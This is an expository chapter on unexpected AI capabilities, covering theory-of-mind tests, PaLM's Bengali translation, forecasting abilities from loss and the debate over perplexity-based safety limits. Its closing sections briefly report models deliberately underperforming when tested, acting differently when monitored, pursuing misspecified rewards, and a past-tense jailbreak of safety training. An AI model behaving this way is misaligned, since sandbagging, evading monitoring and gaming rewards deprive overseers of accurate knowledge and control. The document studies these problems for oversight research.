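| Rival explanation | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The answer was in the prompt or the account | Repeat the test with a fresh account or through the API, without hints |
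| The test was in the training data | Search the data, or use material that is new or has never been public |
| The developer trained the model for the skill after all | Read the training records, or compare versions from before and after each stage |
| A shortcut solves the test | Change details that should change the answer, and others that should not |
| Someone selected the successes | Fix the questions and the scoring in advance, and report every attempt |

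The large authorship study used private reviews, API access and thousands of texts to guard against most of these problems. GPT-4's chess ability fits the training explanation, since OpenAI had filtered the chess games in its training data by the players' strength.

Contamination, the presence of test material in the training data, is often the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Researchers with access to the data can search it for the test questions, but searching for exact wording misses paraphrases and translations. Without access, detecting contamination is virtually impossible, as Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*. Researchers usually write new questions instead. This rules out memorised answers, but the model may still have been trained on hundreds of questions of the same type.

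### The Bengali claim

The claim that PaLM had picked up Bengali without training came from the *60 Minutes* broadcast, but Google had made a narrower claim a year earlier. According to BuzzFeed News, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the company's developer conference that PaLM had "never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English", meaning sentences paired with their translations.

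PaLM did not learn Bengali from the prompt, because a few lines can't supply a language's vocabulary and grammar. Margaret Mitchell's explanation was that a Bengali prompt easily brings out whatever Bengali a model has already learned.

PaLM's training data contradicts the broadcast's claim, because 0.026% of it was in Bengali. It also contradicts Pichai's narrower claim, since Briakou and colleagues found English sentences paired with Bengali ones in the data. To find such pairs, they labelled the language of every token and kept passages that contained both English and another language. They then used a separate network to turn each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning regardless of language, and paired sentences whose numbers were close.

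The pairs were mostly real translations. A French-to-English system trained on 3.3 million of them scored 37.3 on BLEU, compared with 38.1 for one trained on the same number of pairs from a standard collection.

A Google spokesperson told the critics that PaLM had been taught to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but not to translate or answer questions. That is consistent with the search, because the translations were in the data by accident.

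It is less clear how much the translations in the training data mattered. Briakou and colleagues trained small versions of PaLM with and without the 0.5% of training examples that contained translations. Removing those examples lowered a 1-billion-parameter model's score for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English from 12.5 to 5.1, but lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's score only from 24.0 to 22.2. In another run, they removed all the non-English text they could detect. The larger model could still translate somewhat into English, but only from languages in the Latin alphabet, which Bengali does not use. Even with all the data, it scored just 2.6 for the group of languages that includes Bengali, so the experiment can't show how the full 540-billion-parameter PaLM learned to translate Bengali.

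The broadcast showed only a clip, so viewers couldn't tell how often the model failed. On a standard set of 1,012 sentences, the full PaLM averaged 30.9 when translating into English from Bengali and the other less common languages. The English originals came from Wikipedia, which was also in PaLM's training data, so memorization may have raised the score. PaLM could still translate Bengali, and apparently no one had trained it specifically to do so, but the claim that it had learned the language without being exposed to it was wrong.

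### Do chat models have a theory of mind?

Psychologists call the ability to keep track of what other people know, want and believe *theory of mind*. They often test it in children with stories about false beliefs. In one type, Sam finds a bag of popcorn that she can't see into and reads its label, which says "chocolate". What does she think is in the bag? In the other type, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and then Mark moves the cat to a box. Where will John look for it?

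In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave language models 40 such tasks. *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) reports that the first GPT-3 solved about 40% of them and a 2022 version solved 70%, about as many as six-year-olds do. A news article, *Have AI Chatbots Developed Theory of Mind* (2023), reports that the newest models scored higher, with 90% for GPT-3.5 and 95% for GPT-4. Kosinski argued that nobody had set out to build this ability. He reasoned that human language is full of people with different beliefs, so keeping track of those beliefs would help a model predict text.

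#### Small changes to the stories

Within weeks, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) made small changes to the stories that removed the false belief, and GPT-3.5 mostly kept giving the old answer. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, January 2026) used new stories with the same kinds of change, in case newer models had been trained on Ullman's. It tested four models that write out their reasoning before answering: GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. The last column is the average of their scores for answers and reasoning.

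| Change to the story | GPT-3.5, probability of the wrong belief (2023) | Four reasoning models, average score (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 94% |
| Sam can't read | 98% | 81% |
| A friend has told Sam what is inside | 97% | 94% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | 87% | 88% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 13% |
| The cat is *on* the basket, then *on* the box | 97% | 0% |
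| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% | 100% |

Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a high average. If a machine gets 100 simple multiplications right but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers rather than 99% learned to multiply. GPT-3.5 was fragile. When asked what Sam loves eating, it gave the right answer for the transparent bag, but an accidental double space in the prompt switched the answer to chocolate.

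Researchers can select failures as well as successes, and Ullman did not list every change he tried. But his result for transparent containers held up in a systematic test by other researchers, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were both right only 18.8% of the time.

#### Stricter scoring

Kosinski revised his study in response to the criticism. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), each task has a false-belief story, three close variants in which the belief is true, and a reversed version of all four, with popcorn and chocolate swapped. A model solves a task only if it answers all 16 prompts correctly, two for each story. GPT-3.5 now solved 20% of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 75%.

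The drop looks worse than it is because a task counts as solved only if the model gets all 16 prompts right. If a model got each prompt right 90% of the time and its errors were independent, it would solve 0.9¹⁶ = 19% of the tasks. To solve 75%, it would need to be right about 98% of the time. Errors within a task are probably not independent, but all-or-nothing scoring can still make a moderate weakness look like a collapse, just as it can make gradual improvement look like a jump.

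The new design controls for several rival explanations. The stories mention popcorn and chocolate equally often, and the reversed versions reveal whether a model just prefers one of the words. The true-belief stories reveal whether a model assumes the character is always wrong. A research assistant who did not know the purpose of the study wrote the original stories in August 2021, and the models' training data ended soon afterwards, so the models can't have memorised those stories. Their training data almost certainly included descriptions of the classic tests, though.

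#### Why do the changes confuse models?

Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, added one missing step at a time to the story of the transparent container. Without these additions, GPT-4 answered correctly 20% of the time. Stating that anyone can see inside made no difference. Stating that the character looks at the container raised the score to 40%, and adding that she recognises what is inside raised it to 90%. When the story said instead that she recognises what the label says, GPT-4 scored 27%, so the longer text alone doesn't explain the improvement.

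Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 could reason about beliefs but did not infer that a person who looks at a transparent container knows what is in it. However, the sentence of theirs that helped GPT-4 most also nearly gives away the answer. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a model trained only on language has never seen a transparent bag.

De Haan and colleagues similarly attribute the two remaining failures to changes that are obvious only to someone who can picture the room. But the same models did well with a transparent bag, so they can't have a general problem with transparency. Reliance on a shortcut explains the failures at least as well. In the story about an object *on* a container, Claude called it a "classic false belief task" in its reasoning and gave the classic answer. De Haan and colleagues doubt that recognising the test explains the results as a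 whole, since the models also improved on other kinds of social story, such as those involving white lies and sarcasm. The shortcut could still explain these failures if a model has a fairly general skill but applies a familiar template when a story looks familiar enough.

Claude's average on the altered stories fell from 71% to 50% when written reasoning was switched off. The study used only two questions for each kind of change and has no human scores for comparison. Some people might also say that John heads for the basket before he has looked around.

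#### How people do on the same tests

Trott and colleagues gave 41 open models 192 short passages in which one character moves an object while another is present or absent. Human readers also made mistakes, answering correctly 82.7% of the time. The best models reached 74.5% and the average model 56.4%; guessing would give 50%. Only 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to what the second character knew. Larger models did better, though none had more than about 32 billion parameters.

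Some of the skill may come from simple patterns of wording. Both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief to John after "John thinks" than after "John looks in", perhaps because writers often use "thinks" for mistaken beliefs.

The strongest models of 2025 do better than people on some tests. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 gave nearly 100% probability to the place where a character had left an object. Unlike GPT-5, adults let their own knowledge of the object's true location influence their estimates.

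*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) sets a harder task, in which a model has to create a false belief in someone else through planning and action. The reported differences imply success rates of about 80% for GPT-5, 55% for people, 36% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 34% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model could hardly do this just by recognising a familiar story, though strong models vary widely in this skill.

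*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Zhu and colleagues, who trained simple classifiers on the activations of two 7-billion-parameter models. The classifiers could identify separately what the character believed and what was true. The models therefore contained this information, which counts against the ability being a purely verbal trick, although a classifier can find information that a model never uses.

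Outsiders can't tell whether GPT-4 and GPT-5 were trained specifically for this ability, because OpenAI does not publish their training data. The best evidence comes from OLMo 2, whose training data is public. In tests by Trott and colleagues, its 13-billion-parameter version was among the best performers even before dialogue tuning, so a moderate level of this skill does not require that tuning. Current models' better results could come from larger scale, training in reasoning or practice on social stories, and only their developers have the records to distinguish these causes.

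## Can unexpected abilities be forecast?

Before training a large model, developers can forecast fairly well how accurately it will predict text, as measured by its final loss, but not whether it will be able to do specific tasks such as adding three-digit numbers or writing working programs. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) drew this contrast in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. Some abilities stay unknown even after training, until somebody tries the right prompt. Ganguli and colleagues thought the combination of predictable general progress and unpredictable abilities was risky, because the predictable progress makes larger models a safe investment, so companies keep building them without knowing which abilities the models will have.

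### What the formula for loss leaves out

Forecasts of loss rest on a formula that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form, which is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Arora and Goyal's scaling law has this form, with N for parameters, D for training tokens and 1.61 as the unavoidable loss E. The computing power C that training needs grows with N × D. If a developer divides it between parameters and tokens as well as possible, the avoidable part of the loss follows

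L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α + β))

Arora and Goyal's exponents of 0.34 and 0.28 give a combined exponent of −0.15, so ten times the computing power cuts the avoidable loss by about 30%.

The result is an average over all tokens, so it doesn't show which tokens the larger model will predict better. The constants also hold only for one mix of text and one way of training, and they change when a laboratory finds a better recipe, which happens often. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in abilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders had generally guessed. Finally, the formula covers only pretraining, so it leaves out what dialogue tuning and reinforcement learning add.

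Even the loss is hard to forecast from very small models. Lourie and colleagues fitted the formula to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, at each size, they saw no regular curve. With 64 combinations the curve was rough, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are more sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

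Choices of method like these also misled the field. In 2020 Kaplan and others concluded that a developer with more computing power should use most of it to add parameters. In 2022 a DeepMind team found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. Developers who had followed the earlier advice had trained their models on too little text.

### Forecasting test scores

The best-known attempt to forecast an ability is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI predicted how well it would do on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, from models that had used at most a thousandth of the computing power. It fitted the formula

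−average of log(pass rate) = a · C^(−k)

where the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. The logarithm picks up progress that an ordinary score would miss. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts gets 6.9 on this measure, and one that solves it once in 100 gets 4.6, though both would usually score zero if they had only one try.

OpenAI had sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty. Its prediction was very accurate for the group it showed in the report, and nearly as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. Extrapolation would have failed on another task in the report, which asked the model to judge whether a bet had been wise given what the person knew at the time, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been getting worse at this, but GPT-4 got almost everything right.

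The HumanEval method works only for abilities that small models already show at least occasionally. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found a partial way around this limit in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They fine-tuned small models on examples of a task, and these models rose above chance at a smaller scale than models given only a few examples in the prompt. More training examples lowered that scale further. The researchers could then fit a curve to this shift and estimate the scale at which models would show the ability without fine-tuning.

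"Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning" describes a method that fine-tunes current models on a task to predict whether larger models will be able to do it without fine-tuning. The method was tried on four standard tests, including MMLU and GSM8K. In the best cases, it correctly predicted whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to about four times as much computing power as the largest one tested. That range is short, but useful to a developer planning the next model. The method also requires examples of the task, so someone must already have thought of the ability.

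#### How often the trend is smooth

A more common approach is to predict scores from loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often this works. In the favourable case, a task score y follows

y = a · e^(c·x) + b

where x is the model's loss on text it has not trained on. They went back to an earlier study's results on 46 tasks, all from well-known benchmarks, and found that only 18 (39%) improved in this smooth, predictable way. On the other 28, scores got worse as the loss fell, or changed direction, or were too noisy to use, or showed no trend, or jumped.

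The choice of text for measuring the loss can reverse a conclusion. Some models in the earlier study were trained on a web collection called C4 and others on one called RedPajama. On a reading comprehension test, the RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner than the C4 models when the researchers measured loss on C4, but later when they measured it on program code.

Some of the 28 failures may be due more to how the experiments were set up than to the abilities themselves. Ten of the tasks also appeared in another study, and three of them followed a different pattern there. Scores on a common-sense test rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in the other, which gave the models a different number of answer choices. A reading test showed no trend in one study because the models' losses were too similar. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods may make more tasks predictable.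 For now, a developer has to check that a trend exists for each task before relying on it.

Loss is better for comparing models. In their 2026 paper, Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on the same data tend to have the same abilities if they have the same loss, even if they differ in size and architecture. This agrees with what Du and colleagues found. A developer can therefore sometimes know that two models will be equally capable without knowing what either can do.

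#### Reading an expert's solution

Loss on general text is a weak guide to performance on a particular task, partly because most of that text has little to do with the task. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how well a model predicts an expert's written solution. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still give a high probability to the crucial step when given the steps before it.

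The researchers score the model at each token t of the solution and take a weighted average:

proxy = Σ wₜmₜ / Σ wₜ

For example, m could be 1 if the expert's token was the model's first choice and 0 if it wasn't, and w could be larger for rarer tokens. If a model correctly predicts two common words with a weight of 1 each but misses a technical term with a weight of 8, its score is 2/10. Without the weights, it would be 2/3. The team combined ten such scores with eight sets of weights to get 80 proxies.

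They then ranked 18 reasoning models on six hard tests of mathematics, science and programming. The ranking by general loss had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with the true ranking. The best single proxy, chosen without looking at the target test, reached 0.54, and a combination of all 80 reached 0.81. They also used the proxies on early checkpoints to predict a model's accuracy after up to 18 times as much training computation, and their errors were about half as large as with existing methods.

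The expert can be a person or a model, and in the ranking experiment three strong open models wrote the solutions. The method requires an expert that can write the solution, so it could track progress towards a known kind of exploit but could not have revealed that a model was about to find a new one.

#### Upper limits for tuned models

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, deal with a different gap, the effect of training after pretraining. They collected scores from about 7,000 models and asked how good a finished model can be if its developer had a given amount of computing power for pretraining. For each of six tests they fitted an S-shaped curve that 98% of the finished models should fall below:

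upper limit = y₀ + H · σ(a + b · log₁₀ C)

Here σ is the logistic function, y₀ sets the bottom of the curve, and H sets its height. With 10^24 operations, the estimated limit is 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard competition mathematics.

The team tested whether the limits hold over time by fitting them to models from one period and checking them against models from the next. On four of the six tests, the share of new models below the limit stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, the limit kept rising, so the one fitted to older models was too low for the new ones. Pretrained models were already close to the limit on tests of knowledge, but far below it in mathematics and in following instructions. A developer who tested only the pretrained model would therefore have badly underestimated what tuning could add in those two areas.

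These are modest forecasts. Most of the periods were three months long, and the comparisons covered only amounts of computing power that the earlier models had already reached. The curve missed the intended share by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored computing power.

### Forecasting from inside a training run

These methods all compare finished models or track a model's scores. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, instead looked inside models during training for an early sign that they would learn to continue a repeated sequence. This ability depends on induction heads and on an earlier head that supplies them with each previous token. If the earlier head always forms first, its appearance can be used to forecast the ability.

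Howe trained 30 small two-layer transformers, identical except for their random seed, on an artificial language. He measured how strongly each first-layer attention head attended to the previous token, and recorded an alarm when any head's score reached 0.10. Between steps 5,650 and 7,400, the models learned to continue repetitions. The alarm times predicted the order in which the models learned this, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The alarm came a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared, about 15% of the run.

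Howe used half of the runs to derive the rule that the ability arrives between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. The rule was right for all 15 of the other runs. After settling on the rule, Howe also tested it on a wider model, where it was right for 10 out of 10 runs, and on a different artificial language, where it was right for 9 out of 10.

A threshold in the training loss gave the same rank correlation, 0.977, but its median warning was only 50 steps, when the ability was already emerging. A high correlation alone therefore does not make a forecast useful.

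Howe also tested for false alarms with models that could not learn the ability, because their text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. None of these 15 models set off the alarm. He then designed a language in which attending to the previous token is useful for another reason, and trained ten more models that could not learn the ability. All ten set off the alarm. The false alarms disappeared when he also required a small early improvement in copying.

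The fixed delay of 975 steps also did not hold when the training settings changed. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the delay. A ratio worked better. Across 80 runs, the ability typically appeared at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm went off.

The models varied less than the correlation might suggest. The slowest took only 1.31 times as long as the fastest, so guessing step 6,500 for every run would have been off by at most 900 steps. For larger models, Howe could only check the order of events. In OLMo 2, the earlier head had formed by a billion training tokens, when the model could not yet continue repetitions, and the model could do so by 21 billion.

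The method depends on knowing which ability to watch for and what precedes it inside the network. Researchers had identified this for induction heads years earlier, but nobody has published anything similar for exploit writing or for recognising an author. The trap language also shows how easily a plausible sign can mislead.

### How forecasts have turned out

People also forecast AI progress by judgement or by extending trends. On language, mathematics and programming, their forecasts have mostly been too low.

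In August 2021, professional forecasters predicted scores on several benchmarks for June 2022. In *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022), the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt compared these predictions with the results. A larger tournament in 2022 included AI specialists and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute reported on it in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025).

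| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Best score on MMLU by June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (specialists) | gold-level results in July 2025 |
| MATH score reached by June 2025 | 9.3% chance (superforecasters), 21.4% (specialists) | reached |

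The forecasters underestimated some progress, but Steinhardt found that they overestimated how quickly image models would get better at resisting deliberate attacks. More recently, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six forecasting methods by checking how well each would have predicted past results. According to Apollo Research, the researchers predicted a model's user rating from its release date, then its benchmark score from that rating. They expected models with basic scaffolds to solve 54% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified by the start of 2026, and models with optimised scaffolds to solve 87%. In November 2025 Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, above the first forecast and below the second. The forecast depended more on how well people would elicit the models' abilities than on how fast the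 models improved.

#### Task length

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed a measure that should be easier to extrapolate than a percentage. They work at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They record how long skilled people need for each task, and then model the chance that an AI succeeds at a task of length t as

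P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

The number h is the model's time horizon, the value of t at which its chance of success is 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the best models' horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019.

At that pace, the time horizon should have been a little over three hours when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR estimated at least 16 hours, close to the longest it could measure with its existing tasks. Kwa and colleagues had noted that the trend might already have sped up in 2024. AISI's forecasts of security skill were also too low.

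#### ARC-AGI-3 and the Epoch index

A new test can leave forecasters with nothing to extrapolate. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) puts a model in a series of small games without telling it the rules. At its launch in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best models scored under 1%. From a score that low, forecasters can't tell whether models need one small improvement to succeed or many.

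By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on a test set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). On the standard set-up, Astra scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. The adapted set-up explains some of Astra's final 30 points, but even the standard scores rose from almost nothing to more than two thirds in eight months.

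Forecasts of general ability have done better. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, so a surprise on a single test matters less. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by 14 points a year from September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason before answering. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025. A 14-point rise over the next year would have led to about 168. *The Epoch Brief* of November 2026 gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, which is roughly five months ahead of the trend.

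The trend had changed once before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before it, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have missed this change and could not have predicted it from the earlier scores.

Progress may also be speeding up. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. If the estimate is right, a year of progress at the old rate now takes about six months. Most of the increase probably comes from AI that helps with the research. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that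 METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

All of these forecasts were about existing tests or indexes. Nobody was asking in 2022 when a chat model would be able to identify the author of an anonymous review. The record therefore shows how well people predict progress on known abilities, which is easier than predicting unexpected ones.

### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

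In late 2026 the leading laboratories began to discuss whether they could use loss to predict at least when to expect surprises. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using loss this way in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He published it on 22 November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report. OpenAI also disclosed how its models' log-perplexity (another name for loss) had fallen on held-out text from the company's own code.

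| Log-perplexity | What appeared at about that level |
|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | major advances in security and mathematics |
| 0.76 | groundbreaking solutions to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | further abilities, which Pachocki can't name |

Assuming natural logarithms, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means a model's typical probability for the correct next token has risen from 37% to 47%.

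#### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki argues that pretraining creates new abilities, while prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning mostly bring them out. If he is right, a laboratory can monitor the source of unexpected abilities by tracking pretraining loss. Benchmarks also go out of date quickly. Running GPT-2 on most of today's tests would make little sense, but its loss on ordinary text is still informative.

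He is particularly worried that AI will speed up research on pretraining. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and solutions began to arrive in large numbers after it moved to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. He thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as early as 2027. He wants developers to agree on common limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and not to cross a limit until they have reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not suggest a first limit or a date.

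Pachocki writes that it was not clear in advance that these abilities would appear at these levels of perplexity. He does not claim that perplexity can forecast particular abilities. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky went further in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which levels.

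The post lists four weaknesses of perplexity as a measure. It does not correspond to any task people care about. It doesn't register the large gains from step-by-step reasoning. Laboratories use different training data and test text, which makes their figures hard to compare. Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible loss, so it is unclear how much a given improvement means. Suppose the loss falls from 0.76 to 0.69. The avoidable part of the loss has shrunk by 44% if the lowest possible loss is 0.60, but by only 15% if it is 0.30.

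Losses can still be compared across laboratories in some cases. Microsoft reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The figures are comparable because OpenAI let Microsoft use its test text and both companies divide text into tokens the same way. For other laboratories, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested measuring loss per byte, which doesn't depend on how the text is divided into tokens. The laboratories would still have to agree on a text, and Lourie, Hu and Cho found that the choice of text can change which model looks better.

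#### Kaplan's objections

On 4 December Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve. He calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The most important is that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index:

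| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. A limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

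Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could get around the limit at almost no cost. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he argues that changes in training can make the reported loss worse without making the model weaker.

Kaplan's third concern is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. If a training task rewards the wrong thing, the model can learn to pursue the score instead of doing what people want. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning tasks and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Its models with more pretraining have done better on an automatic test for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. Kaplan adds that this trend is harder to interpret because models have become better at noticing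 when someone is testing them. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, mentions a related worry from Anthropic's reply, that laboratories could use a pause in pretraining to find better ways to train.

#### How far apart they are

Pachocki had already pointed out the gap that reinforcement learning leaves, and had asked for limits based on several measurements. Kaplan wants to keep tracking loss alongside other things. They disagree mainly about how much to rely on loss, and each can cite a period that supports his view.

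Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, so most of the progress in those years must have come from the training that follows pretraining, which favours Kaplan's view. From GPT-5.3 onwards the loss fell steeply, and the breakthroughs in mathematics and security came in the same period. This supports Pachocki's view, though Mowshowitz cautions that many things were improving at once, so the timing doesn't prove that the lower loss caused the breakthroughs. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of how the company measured it.

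Their disagreement also depends on whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or brings out ones the base model already has, which researchers have not settled. If the ability behind o3's extra 22 points was already latent in a base model like GPT-4o's, the loss measured that potential correctly but did not show when it would be realized. If reinforcement learning created the ability, the loss could not have predicted the gain.

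In addition to loss, Kaplan would track the abilities of finished models on an index like Epoch's, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also suggests placing outside auditors in the laboratories, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one. An index is limited as a forecasting tool because it rises only when models do better on existing tests, so Claude Opus 4.7's ability to recognise Kelsey Piper's prose would not have affected it. That ability probably lowered the loss very slightly, but nobody could have identified it from the loss alone.

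## Why do unexpected abilities make oversight harder, and what is done about it?

Companies and lawmakers increasingly write if-then safety rules, which require a developer to add certain safeguards if its model can do a certain dangerous thing. Such a rule works only if somebody has thought of the ability, tested for it and got the model to show it. If, for example, 80% of dangerous abilities are on the list of things to test, and the tests reveal 80% of those, the safeguards would apply to 64% of dangerous abilities. A developer could then follow the rule exactly and still release a model without safeguards for the other 36%.

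### The unexpected capabilities problem

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) called this the "unexpected capabilities problem". The group included researchers from universities and think tanks, and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Like Ganguli and colleagues, they argued that particular abilities can improve suddenly even though general performance improves smoothly. A general-purpose model might also be good at so many tasks that nobody can test them all, and people keep finding ways to improve its performance after release. A dangerous ability can therefore appear without warning and go unnoticed.

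Unexpected abilities affect which activities rules should cover. Many existing and proposed rules apply to AI in particular settings, such as law enforcement or critical infrastructure. A regulator can find the organisations in those settings, but can't know in advance who will discover that an ordinary chat model is good at planning a crime. Anderljung and colleagues conclude that rules should cover the development of the most capable models as well as their use.

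Unknown abilities also make misuse even harder to prevent and the spread of models harder to control. A developer can't design safeguards specifically for an ability it doesn't know about. Models spread through publication, theft and imitation, and a company may publish one before learning that it should have kept the model secret.

The argument that unexpected abilities make oversight harder doesn't depend on the claim that they appear suddenly, which is its most disputed part, as Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge. Rules can miss even an ability that develops gradually if nobody tests for it. Claude Opus 4.7's skill at recognising authors may have grown gradually over several generations of models, yet users found it only after release.

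### What tests can't rule out

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in the second *International AI Safety Report* that specific abilities can emerge unpredictably. They add that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these jumps are and don't yet know whether better forecasting methods will help. Their example is that models improved sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. A safety test without such a prompt would have missed the ability.

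Bengio and colleagues describe three weaknesses of testing before release. Many tests don't measure the skill they are supposed to, because a model can find a shortcut to the right option. Test scores are also poor predictors of how models behave in real use. In one study, models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Finally, testers can't foresee every way of using a model. Researchers got past some models' safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

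The last two examples are more about how models behave than what they can do, but they show how much a fixed set of tests can miss. Bengio and colleagues also think it is hard to prove with high confidence that a model *cannot* do something dangerous.

Some models can also tell when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that this became more common during 2025 and that models have deliberately underperformed in some experiments.

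Developers can look for signs of this in a model's written reasoning, but that evidence is getting weaker. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on findings by AISI, says that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their working, and that they sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them. AISI's own summary, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

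### From the training run to the published model
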